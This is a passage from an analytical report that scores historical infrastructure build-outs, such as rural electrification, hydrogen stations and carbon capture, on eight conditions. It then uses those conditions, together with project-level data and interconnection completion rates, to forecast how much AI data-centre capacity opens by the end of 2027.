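Governments subsidised three of the seven networks that got built and three of the six that stalled. The REA's cheap loans of 1935 had both results, since the utilities refused them and the cooperatives built with them. The loans worked where members' bills could cover the cost of the lines afterwards. California's hydrogen grants paid for stations whose sales could not cover their costs.

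Engineers had already proved the technology in most of the cases that stalled, including farm power and the Munich maglev. Edison's 1882 station was almost without precedent, yet it soon made money. Proving that a machine works is still useful, but these episodes include too few immature machines to show its effect.

California had an official target for hydrogen stations from 2004 and missed it by a wide margin. Norway's parliament wanted all new cars sold to be emission-free by 2025 and came close, after years of tax exemptions. Hana Nielsen, an economic historian who studied the early electric car, argues in Anthropocene Magazine's *Why did gasoline cars come to dominate the road* (2021) that governments should use consistent policies and messages to make people expect electric cars to be the default. That fits Katz and Shapiro's point about expectations, but a target won't change expectations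 if nobody believes it.

### Episodes that do not fit

The two strongest conditions together predict that a network will be built and will last if it has a payer and does not score "no" for upkeep. This rule is right for 11 of the 13 decided episodes. It also predicts that the Tokyo–Nagoya line will eventually open.

The rule fails for long-distance fibre, which companies built on a false forecast of traffic. For a few years, investors' belief in that forecast had the same effect as a real gain.

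The rule also fails for farm telephones up to 1920, because families neglected upkeep for about twenty years with no effect on the outcome. If the table had stopped at 1920, upkeep would have looked irrelevant.

Shanghai's maglev barely fits the rule. Fares may not have covered its running costs in the early years, and it is rated "part" for upkeep because the city wanted a demonstration and could cover any loss. The line has stayed in service without growing, so it counts as stalled if judged by its planned extension to Hangzhou.

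### Larger samples

Researchers have tested related ideas on many more projects, though none of them scored the same eight conditions.

*Policy recommendations for a transition to sustainable mobility* (Leibowicz, 2018) compares when infrastructure, vehicles and travel each spread in past American transport systems. Infrastructure spread first, then vehicles, then travel. This supports building ahead of demand, but the comparison includes only systems that spread, so it can't show how often builders went first and few users followed, as happened with Japan's hydrogen stations. Leibowicz also recommends starting in suitable niche markets and favouring technologies that need less new infrastructure, which agrees with the small-start and reuse columns.

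The closest match to the scored table is *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage* (Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues, 2020). In carbon capture and storage, a power plant or factory traps its carbon dioxide and buries or sells it. The study started with all 51 American projects and kept the 39 with enough documents, of which developers had built 20. Two people independently scored each project on 12 traits, then met to explain and debate their scores. The study related the scores to the outcomes with a linear regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Fourteen experts also judged how much weight each trait deserved.

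Capital cost, technological readiness and credible revenue mattered in all three assessments. Developers abandoned 13 of the 14 most expensive projects and finished the other as an ordinary gas plant without carbon capture. Of the 15 successful industrial projects, 11 had arranged to sell their carbon dioxide to oil producers, who pump it underground to push out more oil. A forecaster can check in advance whether a project has a signed buyer, which bears on both the payer and upkeep questions.

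The pattern for subsidies is similar to that in the fourteen episodes. In the regression, successful projects relied less on government incentives than failed ones did. Incentives may not do harm, though, because governments gave the most to large, risky showpiece projects. The experts ranked credible incentives first among the 12 traits, and Abdulla and colleagues count money as more credible when it comes early and without conditions. Projects that promised more jobs were also more likely to fail, apparently because extravagant projects tended to promise more jobs.

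The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, likewise found that $1.1 billion of federal money for carbon-capture demonstrations had mixed results, and that coal projects did worse than industrial ones. Hunt (2026), who is more critical, similarly argues in *How carbon capture is failing the capital discipline test* that even heavily subsidised projects need firm demand and lasting revenue.

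Technological readiness matters much more in the carbon-capture results than in the fourteen episodes, probably because the capture projects ranged from decades-old gas processing to first-of-a-kind power plants. Trouble with permits and lawsuits also ranked fourth in both statistical models, whereas in the fourteen episodes a veto mattered only for projects that could not avoid it. A capture plant sometimes can't avoid one either, because it needs a particular pipeline or storage site. Projects in the sample also fared better than those in the full record. Worldwide, developers had ended or indefinitely shelved more than 100 of 149 such projects planned for 2020.

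The best evidence on whether announcements predict construction comes from green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with renewable electricity. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt followed 190 projects due to open in 2023 through yearly editions of an international database. In 2021, developers had announced 4.3 gigawatts for 2023, but they finished only 0.3 gigawatts, or 7%, on time.

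No project opened on schedule without a final investment decision, the point at which its owners commit the money. Even among projects that had one or were under construction in 2022, only 8% of the capacity was on time. In a later count, IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation* reports that 0.5 of the 12.5 gigawatts announced a year earlier, or 4%, were delivered on time.

These rates measure whether projects were finished on time, so they understate how much developers will eventually build. Of the capacity announced by 2021, 86% was late and only 14% had disappeared from the database. Total capacity has grown by more than 50% a year over five years. The pandemic, the European energy crisis and higher interest rates caused some of the delay. Odenweller and Ueckerdt consider three other causes more lasting: rising equipment costs, slow policy and too few buyers willing to sign contracts, which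 is again a problem of who will pay.

Flyvbjerg's database covers 11,011 projects of 23 types, from solar farms to the Olympic Games, and compares each project's final cost with the estimate at the time of commitment. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues call solar farms, wind farms, power lines and pipelines "modular natives" because builders assemble them from repeated standard units.

| | Modular natives | All other types |
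|---|---|---|
| Projects | 612 | 10,399 |
| Average overrun | 12% | 54% |
| Share more than 50% over budget | 8% | 19% |

The overruns of the other types also have such a fat tail that their average never settles as the sample grows, so a forecast based on it can be badly wrong. But the comparison overstates the support for the theory. Modularity has no accepted measure, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues classed the four types with the smallest overruns as modular. Pipelines, which make up most of that group, overran by 14%, and roads just missed it at 15%. Over half of the other projects are computing projects, which overran by 73% on average. Leaving those out reduces the other types' average from 54% to about 33%, still nearly three times the modular figure.

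The database covers only projects that someone committed to, so it can't show directly what gets built. It does show how much a payer should expect to absorb. The Wall Street Journal's *‘How Big Things Get Done’ Review* (2023) reports an even worse figure from the same research, that only one project in 200 met its schedule, budget and promised benefits.

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) examined how fast energy technologies spread, from cheap household equipment to power plants. Those with a lower cost per unit took less time to go from 1% to 50% of their market, but unit cost explained only about a fifth of the variation in that time. In a separate set of 350 power projects, cost overruns tended to grow with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants and to shrink with size for solar and wind.

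Cars are small units but spread slowly because roads and much of society had to change with them. Wilson and colleagues conclude that small units keep their advantage only where they have access to infrastructure, can replace the older technology and follow common standards. They contrast car chargers, which a country can add one at a time, with piping hydrogen through the gas network, which it has to do all at once.

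Small units do not guarantee a quick start either. *Diffusion of Clean Technologies* (Dugoua and Noailly, 2026) reproduces a timeline in which nuclear power, built in very large units, went from prototype to early adoption within 20 years. Solar panels needed about 30 years to reach the market and another 25 to supply 1% of electricity in Spain and Germany. They spread very fast once they were cheap, so small units may matter more for growth than for getting started.

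### Limits of the comparison

With eight conditions and only 13 decided episodes, one condition could separate the successes from the other episodes by luck. If seven yeses were assigned at random to the 13 episodes, the chance that at least six would fall on the seven successes, as they do for the payer condition, is 43 in 1,716, or 2.5%. If the eight conditions were independent, the chance that at least one would match the successes this closely is about 18%. The carbon-capture study makes luck a less likely explanation, because it started from nearly every American project and also found that credible revenue mattered.

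Hindsight is a bigger problem. Anyone scoring these episodes now knows how they ended, and that knowledge most easily distorts the answer to the payer question. In 1999 most investors would have confidently answered yes for fibre. Better Place's backers, the Munich ministers in September 2007 and the regulators who ran the broadband auction would have done the same for their projects. Scored by what those people believed, the payer condition was met in all seven successes and four of the six stalls, so it predicts the outcome no better than the first-user condition.

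The condition therefore helps only a forecaster who is more sceptical than the people involved and who checks whether anyone has agreed to cover an overrun, whether buyers have signed contracts, and whether an independent estimate of demand matches the builder's.

The boundaries between episodes also depend on the outcomes. The rows break at 1920 and 1935 because the results changed then. A row can also hide large differences. Farm power before 1935 counts as a stall, although almost half of Washington State's farms already had electricity.

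Nine of the fourteen episodes are entirely American, as are the transport and carbon-capture studies. Many French and German farmers lived in villages, so in a table of European cases, the distance between customers might have been a separate condition rather than part of the payer score.

These episodes are also not a random sample. Better Place is well known because it failed expensively, and Pearl Street because it came first. Plans that were dropped with little notice left historians little to write about. The hydrogen study avoids this problem by starting from a list made before the outcomes were known, so its low figures are a more trustworthy guide to what happens to announced plans than any set of famous cases.

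## Forecasting how much AI capacity will run, and when

In the fourteen scored episodes, builders mostly finished and kept a network when someone gained enough to pay for it and its income could cover its upkeep. The table applies the same eight questions to each of AI's needs. Data has two rows because training a model requires different data from using it at work.

| Need | First user | Small start | Payer | Upkeep | Weak rival | Reuse | No veto | Standard |
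|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes |
| Computing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Part |
| Data for training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Data for use at work | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Part | No |

If the rule from the earlier cases holds, companies will build the power and computing capacity that AI needs. The data AI needs for use at work will probably become available more slowly, because an organisation that holds records often gains little by sharing them, as American hospitals showed.

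The payer scores are the most doubtful, as they were for long-distance fibre. The largest AI companies can cover a cost overrun with profits from their other businesses, as JR Central has done, but much of the evidence that customers will want the new capacity comes from the companies selling it.

Computing is rated only "part" on upkeep because chips age quickly. The one-gigawatt site with $35 billion of chips would need about $7 billion of new ones a year to stay current, whereas the owner of a buried fibre cable could wait years for customers at little cost.

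History is a weaker guide to AI for three other reasons. Builders of AI sites compete for the same turbines, transformers and electricians, so one site's progress can delay another's. A few companies make most of the decisions, so a change of mind could stop many projects at once. Finally, the fourteen episodes are mainly useful for forecasting whether a network will appear, but AI companies are already building, and the uncertainty is now about how much they will finish and when.

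### More users or more use

More than a billion people already use AI through phones, computers and networks that were in place before ChatGPT. The supply of new data centres therefore limits how much AI runs more than it limits who can use it.

Suppose a billion people each ask a chatbot ten questions a day, and each answer takes 500 tokens. The answers use 5 trillion tokens a day. An agent that works for hours on a software task might use 5 million tokens. If one person in a thousand gives an agent one such task a day, the agents use as much computing as all the chatbot questions combined.

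If a data centre opens a year late, hardly anyone loses access to AI. The company is more likely to cap heavy use, raise prices or postpone a training run.

Adoption surveys will mostly miss this effect. The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI, and the share saying yes has been rising. But Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, point out that this share does not reflect how intensively firms use AI, which other surveys suggest is still low.

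### How Federal Reserve staff forecast construction

Ordinary statistical models extend past trends, so they do badly when spending suddenly rises. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), by five economists at the Federal Reserve, starts from announced plans instead. It uses records of American data-centre projects from 2003 to September 2025, collected by a construction data company. The method has five steps.

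1. Decide at random whether each planned project survives. On average developers abandoned 33% of projects, and the rate varied between about 20% and 45% from year to year.
2. Start construction on the survivors an average of 11 months after they enter planning.
3. Estimate the construction time from the cost, using the formula below.
4. Spread each project's cost evenly over its construction months and add up all the projects.
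5. Repeat the whole calculation 1,000 times, to see how much the total depends on which projects survive.

If *V* is the project's cost in billions of dollars, construction takes

months = 19.15 + 2.15 ln *V*.

A $100 million site takes about 14 months to build, a $1 billion site about 19, and a $10 billion site about 24. If a planned $1 billion site goes ahead, spending starts about 11 months after the plan appears and runs at about $52 million a month. Because a third of plans fail, the forecast includes an average of $35 million a month for each planned $1 billion site.

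The economists count a project as abandoned if it hasn't started after four years in planning, because about 95% of the projects that do start have started by then. Their 33% abandonment rate is lower than the 46% that another study found for commercial buildings in general.

The main weakness of these rates is that they come from smaller projects than the ones being forecast. The 1,711 projects behind the abandonment rate cost $100 million on average, and only 169 cost more than $250 million. Projects newly planned in 2025 averaged almost $2 billion. Developers abandoned the larger projects in the sample about as often as the others, but that doesn't show how often they will abandon a campus costing tens of billions.

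### The forecast for mid-2026 and the outcome

Brandsaas and colleagues predicted that American data-centre investment would rise from $180 billion a year at the end of 2025 to about $370 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026. In 90% of their simulations, the 2026 figure fell between $240 billion and $450 billion. A few very large projects, such as the Stargate sites that OpenAI will use, account for much of that spread.

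The national accounts have no single line for data centres, so checking the forecast takes three steps. The first is to take business spending on computers, which ran at $406 billion a year in the second quarter, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment* (2026), a government data series. The second is to subtract ordinary computer purchases, which come to about $185 billion if the 2015–2022 trend is extended. The third is to add spending on data-centre buildings, which Egan's *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear* (2026) puts at $49 billion. Egan describes this as one quarter's spending, but it is similar in size to the annual rates in the Federal Reserve paper.

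| Quarter | Forecast from September 2025 | Estimate from official figures |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $180 billion a year | About $190 billion a year |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $370 billion a year | About $271 billion a year |

The forecast was nearly right three months ahead and 37% too high nine months ahead, though the outcome was still within the predicted range. More cancellations can't explain the whole miss. Even if the forecast had assumed a 45% abandonment rate, the worst yearly rate on record, it would have been about $304 billion, which is still too high.

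Delay probably explains part of the gap between forecast and actual investment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. Computer prices were rising at a 13.1% rate (Baker, 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*), so if the growth figure excludes inflation, as such figures in the national accounts usually do, spending in dollars rose even faster. Together, the two sources put data-centre investment at roughly $315 billion a year, which is closer to the forecast but a quarter late. Some of that money paid for higher prices rather than more computing.

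The forecast for the end of 2027 depends much more than the 2026 forecast on plans that did not exist in September 2025. If developers announce new projects at a quarter of their 2024–2025 pace, the method gives $357 billion a year. It gives $612 billion at the same pace and $921 billion at twice the pace. Cutting all three by 27% to match the 2026 miss would give about $260 billion, $450 billion and $670 billion, but that cut would be too large if the missing projects were only late.

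Other published totals are much larger. CoStar News' *Data center capital investment projected to reach nearly $700 billion this year* (2026) reports a JPMorgan estimate for American data centres. Soto and colleagues warn that companies' own capital spending includes things other than AI. The official figures leave out specialised software and equipment that companies assemble themselves. A $370 billion forecast could therefore look far too low by one measure and too high by another.

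### Why Sightline and SemiAnalysis disagree

Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 50% of the data-centre capacity due in 2026 would not open that year. It listed 777 sites of more than 50 megawatts each, announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction. The other 11 gigawatts had only been announced, and construction usually takes 12 to 18 months.

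Sightline had some reason for doubt, because by its count 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late and developers quietly changed the dates of another 10%, as Semafor reports. The other 64% kept to their dates, a far better record than that of green-hydrogen developers, who finished 7% of their announced 2023 capacity on time. Most of the data centres that slipped were delayed rather than cancelled. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline was tracking only nine cancellations.

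SemiAnalysis, which sells competing forecasts, had barely changed its own in six months. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the capacity under construction is a multiple of Sightline's figure, because the two largest cloud companies' sites alone exceed 5 gigawatts. They also argue that most of the announced projects could never have opened in 2026, so their model puts such projects in 2028 or later. In San Marcos, Texas, for example, the developer Cloudburst planned to open 50 megawatts of a 1.2-gigawatt campus in 2026, but some public estimates counted all 1.2 gigawatts.

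Both firms could be right. If 9 gigawatts open in 2026, 44% of the capacity on a 16-gigawatt list would not have opened, but a forecast of 9.5 gigawatts that left out the doubtful projects would be only about 6% too high.

A steady forecast may still be inaccurate, though. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite their prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts running by the end of 2026 as a success, but in June they could compare it only with the company's target. The fair test is to compare how much capacity each firm said would be open on 31 December with how much was open.

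### The denominator decides the completion rate

Texas is the most extreme case. In April 2026 its grid operator was assessing requests from large electricity users for more than 410 gigawatts, compared with the state's record demand of about 85 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for over 87% of the requested capacity, or about 357 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 gigawatts of that as phantom demand, which leaves about 46 gigawatts, or 13% of what data centres requested.

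Developers often apply at several places and build at one (EconoTimes, *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity*, 2026). If a company wants one gigawatt and applies for it at five sites, it adds five gigawatts to the total requested. When it builds at one site, the completion rate is 20%, even though the company got all the capacity it wanted. A Texas law now requires applicants to prove they control their site and to pay a study fee of at least $100,000. Speculative requests have slowed since.

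Records for power plants go back further than those for data centres. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the data firm Interconnection.fyi track requests to connect plants to the American grid. The table shows how much the completion rate depends on which projects are included in the denominator.

| Projects counted | Share completed |
|---|---|
| Power plants leaving the queue in 2025, by capacity | 6% |
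| Power plants that applied in 2000–2019, by capacity | 13% |
| The same plants, by number | 19% |
| Texas plants that applied in 2000–2019, by capacity | 22% |
| Plants that signed a connection agreement in 2000–2021, by capacity | 42% |
| Data-centre projects in the Federal Reserve sample that went on to start construction | 67% |

The 6% comes from Interconnection.fyi, which counted 50 gigawatts entering service and 733 gigawatts withdrawing in 2025, an unusual year because new rules pushed out many weak projects at once. The next four rows come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025). A year later the laboratory found the same 13% for plants that applied between 2000 and 2020, according to the American Public Power Association.

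Small projects finish more often than large ones, so the completion rate is 19% by number of projects and 13% by gigawatts. Of the capacity with a signed agreement, 42% was completed, about triple the 13% rate, while developers later withdrew 43% and 14% was still in progress when the researchers counted.

Power plants are an imperfect guide to data centres, because a developer can cheaply apply to build a plant and then fail to find a buyer for its electricity. A large technology company building for itself already has a use for the site. Past completion rates may also be too low for the future. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that withdrawals slowed to 245 gigawatts in the first half of 2026 and that projects moved faster.

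EconoTimes also describes two estimates for data centres. About 35% of announced American capacity may eventually be built, while Goldman Sachs estimates that about half the capacity planned for the next few years might be ready on schedule. Both could be right, even though fewer projects finish on schedule than finish at all, because projects due soon are further along than announced projects as a whole.

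### A forecast for the end of 2027

Sorting projects by stage allows a different rate for each stage. Sightline's list for 2026 gives the first two stages. For 2027, CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) cites 21.5 gigawatts announced, of which 6.3 were under construction in the spring. The calculation treats both years' figures as worldwide. If the 2027 figures cover only the United States, the total should be higher.

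Projects already under construction mostly need time. Nearly all those due in 2026 should be open by the end of 2027, even if they run a year late. Any delay to a project due in 2027 could push its opening into 2028. For the 2027 projects, the low case therefore assumes that 64% open on time, the share of projects that kept to their dates in 2025. The middle case assumes 74%, which counts only the openly late projects as failures.

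On the Federal Reserve economists' average, a third of the projects that developers had only announced will never start. To finish by the end of 2027, the rest have to break ground by the end of June 2026 if construction takes 18 months, or by the end of December 2026 if it takes 12. Suppose each of them has the same chance of starting every month, with an average wait of 11 months. Counting from the beginning of March, 30% of those due in 2026 would start by the end of June and 60% by the end of December. That is 20% and 40% of all the announced plans due in 2026, including those that never start. The same calculation from the beginning of April gives 16% and 37% for the plans due in 2027.

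| Stage in spring 2026 | Gigawatts | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due in 2026, under construction | 5.0 | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Due in 2026, only announced | 11.0 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Due in 2027, under construction | 6.3 | 64% | 74% | 90% |
| Due in 2027, only announced | 15.2 | 16% | 27% | 37% |
| Gigawatts open by the end of 2027 | 37.5 announced | 13 | 17 | 21 |

SemiAnalysis's main objection changes this result a good deal. If twice as much of the 37.5 gigawatts was under construction, the three totals become 20, 23 and 27. Allowing for both possibilities, a reasonable forecast is that about 20 gigawatts of large data centres, roughly half of what developers announced, will open in 2026 and 2027, with an 80% chance that the total is between 13 and 27. That forecast averages about 10 gigawatts a year, around two-thirds more than the nearly 6 that opened in 2025.

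Longer construction times would lower the forecast. The average site due in 2026 has about 114 megawatts. At $35 billion a gigawatt for chips alone, it would cost at least $4 billion, and the Federal Reserve formula gives a construction time of 22 months for a site of that cost. None of the projects that were only announced in spring 2026 would then be complete by the end of 2027, and the low case would fall to 8.5 gigawatts. But most large sites open in stages, so some capacity should be running before they are finished.

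Politics could also lower the forecast. In June, SemiAnalysis dismissed moratoria because they covered places with few data centres. By August there was one in Texas, where developers plan about a quarter of all American data-centre spending. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the pause put 20% of the American pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). Announced projects contribute about 7.4 gigawatts to the middle case, so losing a fifth of them would lower the middle case by about 1.5 gigawatts.

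Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports that after the November elections the analytics firm Orennia said 191 gigawatts of planned American capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is five times the total capacity on the list for 2026 and 2027, so most of it must be due later or never be built, and it matters more to a forecast for 2030 than to one for those two years. Shortages of skilled workers could matter sooner, since they threaten even large technology companies' projects, according to Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

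Computing will grow faster than electricity use. Suppose sites using 6 gigawatts opened in 2025, and sites using 8 gigawatts open in 2026 and 12 in 2027, while each year's chips need 30% less power for the same work. The 2027 sites would then use twice as much power as the 2025 sites but do about four times as much computing.

### Putting the three needs together

New sites also have to be useful once they open. The target here is for at least 17 gigawatts to open by the end of 2027 and for customers to use most of it. The forecast assumes an 80% chance that enough electricity is available, a 70% chance that companies can obtain and pay for the chips and buildings, and an 80% chance that customers have data in good enough order to use the new capacity. These probabilities are judgements, not measured rates.

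| How the three needs relate | Chance that all three are met |
|---|---|
| As opposed as possible | 30% |
| Independent | 45% |
| Power and computing move together, data is separate | 56% |
| All three move together | 70% |

If the three needs are independent, the chance of meeting all of them is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45%. If they move together completely, all three are met whenever the least likely one is, so the chance is 70%.

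Power and computing are probably linked, because the same few companies pay for both and a cut in their budgets would hurt both. The state of a customer's records has little to do with those budgets. The 56% figure is therefore the most reasonable of the four. It also fits the forecast above, which gives about a 70% chance that at least 17 gigawatts of capacity will open whether or not customers use it.

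Multiplying the probabilities of meeting each need assumes a need is either met or unmet, but shortfalls are usually partial. A late turbine delays one site and a missing record stops one task, so missing the target would more likely reduce how much AI runs than leave sites idle everywhere.

### Signs that should change the forecast

A sign is informative only if failed projects seldom show it. Press releases fail this test, because nearly every project has one.

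| Sign | How it should change the forecast |
|---|---|
| Signed connection agreement | Raise the odds a lot, but not to certainty. Among power plants the completion rate rose from 13% to 42%. |
| Land, power supply and permits secured | Move the project out of the riskiest group once it has at least two of the three, by SemiAnalysis's rule. |
| Turbines or transformers ordered with a deposit | Raise the odds, because quitting now costs the developer money. |
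| Construction started | Use the rates for sites under construction. Few developers abandon a site after this point. |
| No power source named | Lower the odds. |
| Fewer new plans | Lower the forecast for late 2027 and after, and leave 2026 alone. |
| A large AI company cuts its spending plans | Lower every row at once, including sites under construction. |

A quarter of the 140 projects due in 2026 had not disclosed how they would get power, according to Latitude Media (2026). Developers may have private reasons for keeping quiet, so this is weaker evidence than a missing permit.

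Some signs appear in regular public data. ConstructConnect (2026), which tracks building projects, listed $70.8 billion of American data centres due to start construction within six months of April. Checking after six months which projects on such a list have started gives an up-to-date abandonment rate. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for company spending that keeps rising while construction starts level off, which could mean that builders face a shortage or that companies are moving money into software.

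### How to score it later

Anyone who wants to check the forecast should choose the measure now. For gigawatts, Sightline's count of large sites is the natural choice, because the stages came from it. The count should include only capacity that is running, so a 300-megawatt campus with 25 megawatts switched on counts as 25 megawatts.

The national accounts calculation, which estimates investment in dollars, is free to repeat, but Soto and colleagues warn that subtracting an old trend may become less reliable over time. Rising prices already distort the estimate. If ordinary office laptops cost 13% more, the increase is counted as data-centre investment.

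The range can be scored too. One standard rule for an 80% range adds its width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and a lower score is better. A range of 13 to 27 scores 14 if the outcome falls inside it and 34 if the outcome is 29. A range of 5 to 50 scores 45 even if it contains the outcome, so vague ranges score poorly.

The usual score for the 56% forecast is its squared error, which would be 0.19 if the target is met and 0.31 if it is missed. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25. One result isn't enough to tell skill from luck, so each of the four rates in the forecast table should have its own check. The total could come out at exactly 20 gigawatts with every rate wrong if fewer announced projects open than forecast but more sites were under construction than Sightline counted.
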